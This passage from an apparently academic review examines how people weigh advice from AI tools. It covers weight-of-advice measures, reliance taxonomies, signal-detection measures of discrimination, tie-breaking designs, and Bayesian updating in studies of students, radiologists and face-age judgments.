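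In a laboratory experiment at the University of Osaka, described in *Do people rely on ChatGPT more than their peers to detect deepfake news?*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) showed 87 students 30 Japanese news articles each. Some articles were written entirely by humans, some by GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model, and some began with human text that GPT-2 continued. The students estimated what percentage of each article a human had written, saw advice, and estimated again. Their pay depended on one randomly chosen answer. One group saw advice from GPT-4, which the researchers had asked to rate each article in advance. The other group saw another student's initial estimate.

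The average weight was 0.592 for GPT-4 and 0.326 for fellow students. Fu and Hanaki left out the 4.4% of cases in which the weight was undefined and kept the negative ones. GPT-4's advice was only slightly more accurate than the students', scoring 72.1% against 71.9%. Answering "50" every time would have scored 60.3%. Because the two groups didn't receive identical advice, the result doesn't isolate the effect of the label.

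Fu and Hanaki ran more sessions in 2025 with 133 other students. The weight for GPT-4 was 0.505, and people gave slightly more weight, 0.551, to estimates from linguists. Fu and Hanaki think the fall for GPT-4 mostly reflects differences between the groups, as students had become more familiar with AI tools over time. They had also moved a questionnaire about ChatGPT from after the task to before it, so they can't rule out that the questions had an effect. Either way, a weight of advice measured in 2023 may not hold for the same model two years later.

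### What an average weight leaves out

An average of 0.5 could come from people who all go halfway, or from a group in which half the people copy the tool and half ignore it. The general practitioners were closer to the second case. Only 12% of their weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. The Osaka students compromised far more often. Fu and Hanaki report how many answers changed and, among those, how many matched the advice, and multiplying the two gives a breakdown to set beside the doctors':

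| Person and adviser | Average weight | Kept initial judgment | Moved part of the way | Adopted the advice exactly | Went past the advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors, QCancer | 0.54 | 29% | 44% | 27% | Counted as adopted |
| Students, GPT-4 | 0.59 | 12% | 68% | 16% | 4% |
| Students, another student | 0.33 | 27% | 67% | 3% | 3% |

(For the students, the fourth column also includes any who moved away from the advice.)

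The doctors and the students with GPT-4 had similar averages but behaved quite differently. Students who saw GPT-4's estimates were much more likely to adopt them exactly than students who saw a peer's, and less than half as likely to leave their own estimates alone. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues of more than 100,000 judgments from 49 experiments, compromise was the most common response overall and full adoption was fairly rare. But responses varied a great deal across studies and individuals, and in some studies people ignored advice more often than they compromised.

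An average weight can be a poor guide to what individuals believe about the tool. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* shows that, if people combine estimates according to how precise they think each one is, a weight of w means they treat the tool as w/(1 − w) times as precise as themselves, so a weight of 0.75 means three times as precise. The doctors' average weight of 0.54 gives a ratio of about 1.2, as if a typical doctor thought the calculator slightly more precise than their own judgment. But in 29% of responses doctors gave the calculator no weight, and in 27% they trusted it completely, so 1.2 describes very few of them.

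Some researchers therefore treat whether people move and how far they move as separate questions, as *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* does. Fu and Hanaki found that students were more likely to change their answer when the advice was further from it, but when they did change it, they stopped further short of the advice. They interpret this as caution about surprising advice. This doesn't follow, because they measured the shortfall in points rather than as a share of the distance. Someone who always goes halfway stops 5 points short of advice 10 points away and 20 points short of advice 40 points away, but is equally cautious both times.

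### Why movement can't be scored as right or wrong

Even better averages and finer breakdowns describe only how people respond to the tool, because none of the formulas in this section includes the correct answer or the strength of the evidence. In the 2025 Osaka sessions, students gave the linguists the most weight, but the linguists' estimates were less accurate than GPT-4's, at about 69% against 72%. The weights alone would wrongly suggest that the linguists were more accurate. Fu and Hanaki give the linguists' score only for reference, because they hadn't paid the linguists for accuracy.

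Even a perfectly measured weight can fail to distinguish good judgment from bad. Suppose three people answer many questions, always starting at 40 and always seeing advice of 60. The correct answer is 60 for half the questions and 40 for the rest.

- The first person goes to 50 every time and is always wrong by 10.
- The second adopts the advice whenever it is correct and ignores it whenever it is wrong, so they never make an error.
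- The third does the reverse and is always wrong by 20.

All three have an average weight of 0.5. If the questions were yes-or-no, the second and third would both have a switch rate of 50%. To tell them apart, a researcher has to compare how people responded to good advice with how they responded to bad advice.

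## Measuring whether people can tell good advice from bad

That comparison requires knowing whether the initial judgment, the advice and the final judgment were each right for every answer. For yes-or-no questions, there are eight combinations. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that only four of them reveal anything about reliance. The table compares their labels with those of an older scheme, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view.

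| Initial judgment | Advice | Final judgment | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
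| Right | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Excluded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Excluded |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Excluded |

In the bottom four rows, the person and the tool agreed from the start, so the experiment can't measure the tool's influence. A person who drops the shared answer has followed neither the tool nor their own first answer, and Schemmer and colleagues doubt that this counts as reliance.

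Including these rows can make people seem to over-rely on a tool they ignored. Suppose a person is right on 70 questions out of 100 and a tool is right on 80, and their mistakes are unrelated. The tool is wrong on 20 questions, and the person is also wrong on 6 of those. Even if the person ignores the tool completely, the traditional scheme gives them an over-reliance rate of 30%. Schemmer and colleagues also argue that it matters ethically whether a doctor gave up a correct diagnosis because of the tool or would have missed it anyway.

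Researchers have not settled on one scheme. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 used the traditional view and 10 used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. The other two used a scheme by Cabitza and colleagues, based on whether the tool's influence helped or harmed the decision. The labels sometimes conflict. When someone starts with a wrong answer and adopts correct advice, Schemmer and colleagues call it "correct AI reliance", while Cabitza and colleagues call it "beneficial over-reliance".

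### Two fractions and some simpler counts

Schemmer and colleagues turn the four informative cases into two fractions:

relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + incorrect self-reliance)

relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + incorrect AI reliance)

Relative AI reliance is how often a person switches to the tool's answer when their own was wrong and the tool's was right. Relative self-reliance is how often they keep their own answer when it was right and the tool's was wrong. In the example, someone who switched on 12 of the 24 questions that only the tool got right would have a relative AI reliance of 50%. If they kept their answer on 7 of the 14 that only they got right, their relative self-reliance would also be 50%. An ideal user of advice would score 100% on both.

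Simple counts of over-reliance use a different denominator. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance as the number of correct initial judgments that people changed to incorrect ones because of the advice, divided by the number of initial disagreements. Someone who always copies the tool has an over-reliance of 10% if the tool is right in 90 out of 100 disagreements, and 50% if it is right in 50. Their relative self-reliance is zero in both cases. The count is a fair measure of how much harm the advice did, but it mixes the person's behaviour with the tool's accuracy.

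Thirteen of the 22 experiments reported over-reliance, but only eight reported under-reliance. Over-reliance alone doesn't measure whether people can tell good advice from bad, because people who ignore all advice have an over-reliance of zero.

Some researchers prefer a single number. In *Knowing About Knowing*, He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023) report the two fractions along with accuracy after initial disagreement, the share of disagreements that end in a correct final judgment. In the example, someone who copies the tool in all 38 disagreements gets 24 right, or 63%, while someone who never follows it gets 37%. With a good tool, this number goes up when people copy more.

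Schemmer and colleagues tried out their two fractions in an experiment with 200 people, who each judged whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. The advice came from a support vector machine, an older kind of machine-learning program. It classified 86% of reviews correctly, but the researchers picked reviews so that half of its advice was wrong. One group saw only the program's answer, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it.

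Without highlighting, people followed correct advice 29.6% of the time (relative AI reliance) and rejected wrong advice 71.9% of the time (relative self-reliance). They therefore followed wrong advice 28.1% of the time, about as often as correct advice, so they were reluctant to switch but had almost no ability to tell when they should. Schemmer and colleagues, however, took the 71.9% as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice quite well.

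### Hits, false alarms and discrimination

Signal detection theory was developed to study people such as radar operators, who have to decide whether a blip is an aircraft. It measures how well someone can tell a signal from noise separately from how readily they report a signal. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to advice, treating following correct advice as a hit and following incorrect advice as a false alarm. The paper counts both only where the person first disagreed with the tool, so for yes-or-no questions the hit rate equals relative AI reliance, and the false-alarm rate equals 100% minus relative self-reliance.

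In the model, each piece of advice strikes the person as more or less convincing. Correct advice is more convincing on average, but impressions vary, so some wrong advice seems better than some correct advice. The person follows any advice that seems convincing enough to pass their personal threshold. Two numbers describe this behaviour:

- Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the average impression that correct advice makes and the average impression that incorrect advice makes, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the person can't tell them apart.
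- Response bias, c, is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between those two averages. Above zero, the person tends to reject advice. Below zero, they tend to accept it.

Both come from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For the people in the hotel-review experiment who saw only the verdict, d′ was 0.04 and c was 0.56. Those who saw the highlighted words followed correct advice 38.9% of the time and incorrect advice 30.5% of the time, giving a d′ of 0.23 and a c of 0.40. The highlighting may have helped a little, but the increase in following correct advice was borderline significant. People judging these reviews unaided were right about 55% of the time, so their own judgment gave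 them little basis for checking the program's advice.

Berger and colleagues used ten datasets from earlier experiments, with over 41,000 yes-or-no judgments by 1,229 people. Dermatologists judged skin lesions and endoscopists judged colonoscopy videos, while members of the public looked for deepfakes, fake reviews and false headlines, or predicted whether offenders would be arrested again. The AI tools were right 77% of the time on average. Nearly all were classifiers trained for a single task, and the only chatbot was ChatGPT 3.5, which checked the headlines. The results may therefore not carry over to current AI systems.

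People disagreed with the tool in about a third of cases. When the tool was right, they adopted its answer 34% of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80% of the time, which means that they followed wrong advice 20% of the time. Putting the two rates into the formulas gives

d′ = −0.41 − (−0.84) ≈ 0.43

c = −½ × (−0.41 − 0.84) ≈ 0.63

A d′ of 0.43 is low. Someone with that d′ who saw one correct and one incorrect piece of advice side by side would pick the correct one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing. A c of 0.63 indicates a marked tendency to reject advice. With the same d′ and a c of zero, people would have followed about 58% of correct advice and 42% of incorrect advice.

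These figures are calculated from pooled rates, and people differed a lot from one dataset to another. For four of the ten datasets, Berger and colleagues also had to infer how often people accepted advice, because different people had answered with and without the tool. If 40% of the unaided group disagreed with the tool on a case and 25% of the advised group did, they would estimate that 15 of every 40 people who would have disagreed, or 37.5%, accepted the advice. This is a reasonable method, but it doesn't directly measure individual people changing their minds.

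### What else can raise d′

People can also have a positive d′ without judging the advice at all. For example, suppose someone gets 70% of questions right, makes mistakes through random slips, and never looks at the tool. They rethink one question in four from scratch and repeat their first answer on the rest. They will change to the right answer 17.5% of the time when they were wrong and the tool was right (70% of a quarter), and to the wrong answer 7.5% of the time when they were right and the tool was wrong (30% of a quarter). Those rates give a d′ of about 0.5, slightly higher than the d′ from Berger and colleagues' pooled rates.

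Ordinary inconsistency could have been a problem in some of the datasets. In the colonoscopy study, endoscopists judged the same videos at least two weeks apart, first without the tool's diagnosis and then with it, and some of their judgments must have changed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis. Here too, the remedy is a control group that gets no advice.

People may also use their own confidence to decide when to switch to the AI's answer. Someone who is usually wrong when unsure, and who switches only when unsure, will follow correct advice more often than incorrect advice without considering the advice itself. This strategy is sensible and might satisfy a researcher interested only in good decisions, but it shows that people know something about their own limits, not that they can spot bad advice.

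A low d′ can also result from the kind of errors a tool makes. Schemmer and colleagues distinguish systematic errors, which follow a pattern that people could learn, from random ones, which nobody can detect. If a tool's errors are all random, they argue, the best policy is to always follow either the tool or one's own judgment, whichever is more accurate on average. People who do this show no discrimination, even though they are making the best decisions available to them.

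Systematic errors aren't necessarily easier to catch than other errors. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, 46 people used a tool to decide whether patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever. One version was trained on data with too many dengue cases, so it favoured that diagnosis. People matched their reliance to the tool's accuracy less well with this version than with one trained on balanced data, even though the biased version's errors had an obvious pattern.

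### Why accuracy alone can't show use of the evidence

Berger and colleagues also give a formula for how accurate a person will be with advice. It adds up the three ways of ending with a correct answer, assuming that people never change an answer the tool agrees with and that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the tool's:

accuracy = P × A + P × (1 − A) × (1 − F) + (1 − P) × A × H

P is the person's accuracy alone, A is the tool's, H is the hit rate and F is the false-alarm rate. For a person who is right 70% of the time and a tool that is right 80% of the time, with the pooled rates of 34% and 20%, this gives

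0.56 + 0.14 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.34 ≈ 0.754

The advised person is right about 75% of the time. The table compares this with other ways of handling disagreements.

| What the person does when they disagree with the tool | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps their own answer | 0% | 0% | 70% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 75% |
| Responds like the people in the ten datasets | 34% | 20% | 75% |
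| Always copies the tool | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Always knows which of them is right | 100% | 0% | 94% |

A researcher who looked only at final accuracy would rank someone who copies blindly above someone with some ability to tell good advice from bad. They also couldn't distinguish the second person from someone who decides by coin toss. The last two each gain about 5 points over working alone, and a before-and-after study would correctly report that the advice had helped them.

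The two numbers from signal detection theory explain the gap between 75% and 80%. People in this position reject too much advice from a tool that is more accurate than they are. If they kept a d′ of 0.43 but used the best threshold, they would follow about 93% of correct advice and 85% of incorrect advice, and they would be right 80.4% of the time, which is hardly better than copying the tool. Only better discrimination could take them toward 94%. How far they should lean toward the tool also depends on how serious each kind of mistake is, which the accuracy formula leaves out.

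Schemmer and colleagues set a demanding standard for the same reason. They say that people rely on advice appropriately only if they do better with it than either they or the tool would do alone. Neither group in their hotel-review experiment met that standard. The tool was right on half of the selected reviews, and people who saw the highlighted words went from 53.9% correct without its advice to 56.3% with it, which was not a significant improvement. The test is useful because nobody can pass it just by copying the tool's answers. But people can fail it while making very good use of a tool that is nearly always right, because they have so little room to improve on its answers.

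### Letting a second person break the tie

Berger and colleagues propose a procedure called the hybrid confirmation tree, in which nobody has to judge the AI's advice. A person and an AI system each judge the case separately, and if they agree, their shared answer is the decision. If they disagree, a second person judges the case independently and breaks the tie. For example, someone who is good at reading X-rays but poor at evaluating advice can do this job well.

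In the running example, suppose the second person is also right 70% of the time. The first person and the tool are both right on 56 questions out of 100, and the second person settles 70% of the 38 disagreements correctly, for a total of 82.6%. This is better than an advised person (75%) and better than copying the tool (80%).

However, the same cases tend to be hard for both people and AI systems, so the real benefit is smaller. Across the ten datasets, the tie-breaker sided with the tool in 71% of the disagreements where the tool was right, but rejected its answer in only 47% of those where the tool was wrong. At those rates, accuracy in the example is about 80%, the same as from copying the tool's answer.

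Even so, the arrangement beat giving one person advice in all ten datasets, by between 0.2 and 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 points overall. Berger and colleagues calculated these results by pairing up answers that people had already given, so nobody has yet seen how tie-breakers behave when they know that a colleague and a machine disagree. The method also has several costs:

- A second person has to look at between 20% and 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. That is expensive if the second person is a radiologist.
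- When the tool was wrong, the tie-break method was right about 12 points less often than an advised person. It came out ahead only because the tools were right much more often than they were wrong.
- It works badly when people are poor at the task. In the fake-review dataset, people alone were right 51% of the time and the tool was right 87% of the time. By Berger and colleagues' formula, a tie-break would reach only about 69%.

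Berger and colleagues suggest using the most skilled people as tie-breakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. In the data, a strong second person raised accuracy much more than a weak one lowered it.

### Attempts to improve discrimination

A change that makes people reject more advice will reduce over-reliance even if they are no better at telling good advice from bad. Likewise, a change that makes people follow more advice will reduce under-reliance, and some explanations seem to have this effect. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples had higher relative AI reliance than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than people who saw no explanation. The examples probably led them to follow more advice without making them better at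 judging it.

A combined score can rise even when people get no better at telling good advice from bad. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, adding explanations raised the overall share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations made people follow advice slightly more often, by about the same amount whether the advice was right or wrong, so the paper warns against reading the improvement as a better ability to tell them apart.

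The same pattern appeared when researchers tried to make people more careful. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), Bo, Wan and Anderson gave 400 people advice from GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model. Each person answered two difficult logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question before and after seeing the advice. The researchers arranged for half of the advice on the LSAT questions to be wrong.

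One group saw ordinary advice with an explanation. A second group saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. For a third, the researchers highlighted in red the words to which the model had assigned a low probability. The last group saw the model's reasoning without its answer, so they had to work out for themselves what it recommended. These are the results for the LSAT questions:

| Form of the advice | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | d′ | Ratio reported by Bo and colleagues |
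|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 66% | 56% | 0.26 | 1.17 |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 0.70 | 1.62 |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 0.36 | 1.35 |
| Answer left out | 58% | 37% | 0.53 | 1.54 |

The ratio in the last column, which Bo and colleagues call the appropriate reliance ratio, is roughly the second column divided by the third. Each of the three changes led people to follow incorrect advice less often, and the reductions were significant for the highlighted words and the missing answer. Those two groups also followed correct advice less often, although that drop could have been due to chance. Only the reminder raised the ratio significantly.

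The evidence that the reminder helped is weak. Bo and colleagues compared the ratio twelve times across the two tasks, so one result at p = 0.04 is not surprising. The reminder did not significantly improve the ratio on the jar estimates. Each group also gave only about 170 usable answers to the LSAT questions, split between correct and incorrect advice, so the d′ values are rough.

When two people are equally good at telling good advice from bad, the warier one gets a higher ratio. Suppose both have a d′ of 0.43. The wary person follows 34% of correct advice and 20% of incorrect advice, for a ratio of 1.7. The trusting person follows 80% and 66%, for a ratio of 1.2. An intervention that only made people warier would therefore appear to improve appropriate reliance, which is a good reason to report d′ as well.

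On the jar estimates, people followed both good and bad advice less often when it left out the answer. If any movement toward the advice counts as following it, people who saw ordinary advice followed it 91% of the time when it was worth following and 85% of the time when it wasn't. When the answer was missing, the figures fell to 67% and 57%. People's ability to tell good advice from bad, measured by d′, barely changed, from 0.30 to 0.26. They followed less advice overall perhaps because some of them didn't bother to finish the calculation.

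These figures also depend on how far someone has to move toward the advice to count as following it. With ordinary advice, people followed bad estimates 85% of the time if any movement counted, 61% if they had to move more than halfway, and 32% if they had to adopt the estimate almost exactly. The same answers can therefore look like severe or fairly mild over-reliance.

The LSAT questions had five options, so a person and the tool could disagree and both be wrong, which can't happen with a yes-or-no question. Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance, because the person gained nothing by it. Schemmer and colleagues' relative self-reliance, by contrast, includes only people who started with the right answer. Just 36% of initial answers to the LSAT questions were right, so many of the people Bo and colleagues counted as over-relying had started with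 a wrong answer. The LSAT figures therefore aren't directly comparable with those from the hotel reviews.

Bo and colleagues paid a bonus for correct answers both before and after the advice, and they acknowledge that some participants may have hedged. Hedging would make people switch more often to both good and bad advice, which would lower every group's measured ability to tell the two apart.

Participants also rated their confidence before and after the advice. On the LSAT questions, confidence rose more when participants had made the wrong choice about whether to follow the advice than when they had made the right one, so asking them how sure they felt would not have helped identify their mistakes.

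## Working out how far a person ought to move

Hit rates and false-alarm rates describe advice that a person either follows or rejects. Someone who states a degree of belief can also move part of the way toward the advice, so researchers need to know how far the person should have moved. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new information, gives an exact answer if researchers know the person's initial belief and how reliable the tool is.

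Suppose someone looks at a photograph and is 70% sure that the person in it is over 21. A tool that is right about 80% of people over 21 and 80% of people under 21 then answers "under 21". If the viewer's 70% is accurate, then out of 100 people the viewer is 70% sure are over 21, 70 are over 21 and 30 are under. The tool answers "under 21" for 14 of the 70 and 24 of the 30, which is 38 people in all. Since 14 of those 38 are over 21, the viewer should now be 14/38, or about 37%, sure that the person is over 21.

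The calculation is quicker with odds, which divide the chance that something is true by the chance that it is false:

final odds = initial odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the message counts as evidence. Here it is the rate at which the tool answers "under 21" for people over 21 (20%), divided by the rate for people under 21 (80%), which is 0.25. Multiplying the initial odds of 70/30, or 2.33, by 0.25 gives final odds of 0.58, which is again a probability of 37%.

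Suppose the viewer's final judgment is 54%, or odds of 1.17. The viewer has halved the initial odds, but the message was strong enough to quarter them. Quartering the odds means halving them twice, so the viewer has given the message half its proper weight.

The same message calls for very different movements from different starting points:

| Initial judgment | Correct final judgment after "under 21" | Correct movement |
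|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 30 points |
| 70% | 37% | 33 points |
| 90% | 69% | 21 points |
| 99% | 96% | 3 points |

A person who drops from 99% to 96% has given the message its full weight, but a person who drops from 70% to 54% has given it only half. The weight of advice can't show this difference because it measures how far a person moves without accounting for how sure they were at the start.

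### Separate weights for the message and the initial judgment

In 1980 the economist David Grether proposed a more general version of the rule, which lets researchers describe the ways in which people depart from it. In logarithms, it reads

log(final odds) = s × log(initial odds) + a × log(likelihood ratio)

where s is the weight a person gives to their own initial judgment and a is the weight they give to the advice. If both weights are 1, this is Bayes' rule. If a is below 1, the person makes too little of the message. If s is below 1, they let go of their initial judgment too easily and drift toward 50%.

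One answer is not enough to find both weights. The final judgment of 54% fits a person who gave their own starting view its full weight and the message half its weight (s = 1, a = 0.5). It also fits a person who gave the message its full weight but treated their own 70% as though it were 82% (s = 1.82, a = 1). To separate the two, researchers need many judgments from different starting points.

Underweighting is common in experiments that tell people exactly how reliable a signal is, but it isn't universal. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) gave 500 people signals of 16 different strengths about which of two equally likely possibilities was true. People underweighted signals that were right at least two thirds of the time and overweighted those that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as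 about twice as strong as they were. On the fitted curve, people switch from overweighting to underweighting at a reliability of about 64%. They treat a signal that is right 80% of the time as if it were right about 76% of the time, and a 55% signal as if it were 56%. The experiment didn't involve AI, but if the pattern carries over, people who underweight a good tool may overweight a poor one.

### When the tool and the person make the same mistakes

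The 37% in the example depends on the assumption that the tool is just as accurate on faces the viewer misjudges as on other faces. But a 19-year-old who looks 25 to a person will often look 25 to a program working from the same photograph.

Suppose again that the tool is right about 80 of the same 100 faces, but this time it misjudges half of the 30 people who look older than they are and gets 65 of the other 70 right. The table shows how many people are really over 21 for each answer the tool gives.

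| The tool's mistakes | After the answer "over 21" | After the answer "under 21" |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the viewer's | 56 of 62 (90%) | 14 of 38 (37%) |
| Often the same as the viewer's | 65 of 80 (81%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |

When the tool's mistakes overlap with the viewer's, agreement is weaker evidence that the viewer is right, because the tool would often have agreed even if the viewer was wrong. In this example, disagreement is also stronger evidence that the viewer is wrong. A viewer who knows only that the tool is right 80% of the time, and assumes that its mistakes are unrelated to their own, would be too sure of their own answer whether the tool agreed or disagreed.

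The likelihood ratio has to come from cases that look the same to the person as the one they are judging. If the person already knows everything that went into the tool's answer, they should not move at all, however accurate the tool is.

When a tool gives probabilities, ignoring the overlap can move people in the wrong direction. Suppose 10% of patients have a certain lung condition, and a program analyzes one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 30%. Someone who knows nothing else about the patient has reason for concern, because 30% is well above average. But suppose a radiologist has seen a shadow on the same X-ray and put the chance at 60%. If the program usually gives at least 70% when the condition causes a shadow like that, its 30% is a reason for the radiologist to come down from 60%. A radiologist who treats the program's figure as separate evidence would instead go up to about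 85%.

### What radiologists did with an AI's predictions

Agarwal and colleagues looked for these errors in their radiology experiment, which used the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospitals. The radiologists moved a slider to give the probability of each condition, and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The program, CheXpert, supplied probabilities calculated from the X-ray alone. The researchers decided at random whether a radiologist also saw the patient's clinical history. Before starting, the radiologists read about the program's past performance and saw its output for 50 example patients.

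Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers asked five chest specialists at Mount Sinai to assess every patient, and counted a condition as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" in this study therefore means agreement with this panel.

By this standard, the program was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers used a common measure of accuracy, the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition receives a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. The program scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of its predictions with the radiologists' would have scored 0.88. When radiologists could see the program's predictions, the gap between their probabilities and the program's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they became no more accurate. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their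 error by 4.0%.

Radiologists' average performance was flat because gains in some cases offset losses in others. They did better with the program when it gave a condition a very low probability, and worse when it gave a probability in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they had been unsure, and worse when they had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Extra information can't make a perfect reasoner less accurate on average, because someone who followed Bayes' rule with accurate beliefs about the program would at worst ignore it. Underweighting alone can't explain these losses either. A person who moves in the right direction but not far enough ends up between their own judgment and the ideal one, and Agarwal and colleagues show that whenever such a person changes a decision, the change is an improvement. To lose accuracy, the radiologists must sometimes have moved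 too far or the wrong way.

To find out, the researchers needed to estimate what an ideal reasoner would have concluded about each patient. They used the designs in which the same radiologist judged the same patient with and without the program, which gave them 11,420 judgments. They then trained a statistical model to predict the specialists' verdict from the program's probabilities and the radiologist's unaided ones. Finally, they fitted Grether's rule under different assumptions about how radiologists treat the overlap:

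| Assumption about the radiologists | Weight on the program (a) | Weight on their own judgment (s) |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore the overlap | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| They allow for it, one condition at a time | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| They allow for it, using all the conditions together | 0.53 | 1.02 |

The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fits the data much better than the others, and it is the only one that reproduces the harm from uncertain predictions. In the age example, someone with weights of 0.26 and 0.88 would go from 70% to about 60%, but the correct figure is 37% if the mistakes are unrelated.

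All the versions show radiologists giving the program too little weight, but the estimated shortfall ranges from about half to three quarters of the proper weight, depending on the assumption. A figure for underweighting therefore means little unless the reader knows which benchmark was used to calculate it.

The researchers also sorted the readings by what would happen if a radiologist ignored the overlap but made no other mistake. Error here is the gap between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale from 0 to 1.

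| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of readings | Actual change in error with the program | Change in error under ideal updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no further than the ideal | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Right direction, but further than the ideal | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

Smaller losses in three quarters of the readings almost exactly cancel a large gain in the remaining quarter. An ideal reasoner would have gained in every row.

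The estimates rest on the assumption that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything that both the radiologist and the program took from the image. If a radiologist noticed something in the X-ray that none of the sliders recorded, the calculated ideal is slightly off. The averages also combine varied results, since 48% of radiologists improved with the program. CheXpert is an image classifier from 2019 that gives numbers without reasons. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether people would treat generative AI the same way, and a system that gave reasons might at least make it easier to notice the overlap between its information and the radiologist's.

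These errors change how a hospital would want to use the program. The researchers calculated the best way to divide up cases of possible airspace opacity (cloudy areas in the lungs), based on how the radiologists actually behaved. Even when missing an opacity would be very harmful, radiologists should handle only about half of the cases, and most of those without seeing the program's prediction.

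*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* uses a theoretical model to explore how this depends on overlap, the share of the AI's information that the person already has. It assumes that people always treat the AI's answer as separate evidence, and so count the shared information twice. When there is little overlap, people benefit from the AI despite this mistake. At intermediate levels, a weak AI makes them do worse, and only a sufficiently strong one makes up for the double counting. When there is a lot of overlap, either the person or the AI should decide alone. The paper also argues that overlap stays roughly constant as an AI improves, if it keeps drawing on the same pool of sources. The results would not apply to people who learned to allow for the overlap.

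### The largest moves came from the surest people

Radiologists saw probabilities, but many tools give only a verdict. In the face-age experiment by Kovach and colleagues, which produced 60,252 pairs of initial and final judgments, the tool answered only "over" or "under" 21. It answered "under" for 17.5% of the people over 21 and 70% of those under 21, so the likelihood ratio of "under" was 17.5/70, or 0.25, as in the worked example. The likelihood ratio of "over" was 82.5/30, or 2.75.

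In 78.6% of cases people didn't change their judgment at all. When they did, they almost always moved toward the tool. The average movements, with the unchanged judgments included, are almost the reverse of what Bayes' rule implies:

| Initial judgment that the person is over 21 | Tool's message | Average movement toward the tool | Movement under Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% or less (average 2.5%) | Over 21 | 29 points | About 4 points |
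| Just below 50% | Over 21 | 8 points | About 24 points |
| Just above 50% | Under 21 | 8 points | About 32 points |
| 90% or more (average 97.6%) | Under 21 | 20 points | About 7 points |

The last column assumes that the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the person's, and starts from the average or the middle of each group. When the message confirmed a judgment of 90% or more, people moved less than 1 point on average.

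Grether's rule fits these data badly. The best fit gives a weight of 0.51 to the message and 0.78 to the initial judgment, with a slight tilt toward "over 21". But every version of the rule predicts that movement shrinks toward zero as the initial judgment approaches 0% or 100%, and in the experiment it grew. Under Bayes' rule, a person who starts at exactly 0% should not move at all, because zero odds multiplied by any number are still zero.

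Kovach and colleagues compared it with two rules that treat the message as a rough statement about the answer instead of a signal with a known strength:

- Under the contraction rule, a person moves a fixed share of the way toward a typical belief for each message. The best fit has people moving 23% of the way to 14% after "under 21".
- Under weighted inertial updating, people leave their judgment alone if it already agrees with the message, and otherwise move a fixed share of the way to 50%, the nearest belief that doesn't contradict it. The best fit is 56% of the way, so a person at 90% would drop by about 22 points and a person at 60% by about 6.

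Grether's rule captured 42% of the variation that the best possible rule could have predicted, and the other two captured about 91% each. Two of the three researchers had helped to devise inertial updating, but the two rules' advantage over Grether's held up on data the researchers had kept back for testing. That advantage is only on average, though. When the researchers fitted the three rules to each participant separately, Grether's was the best for 37.7% of people, more than either rival. A version of inertial updating that replaced the 50% threshold with personal thresholds beat Grether's rule for 62.3% of participants.

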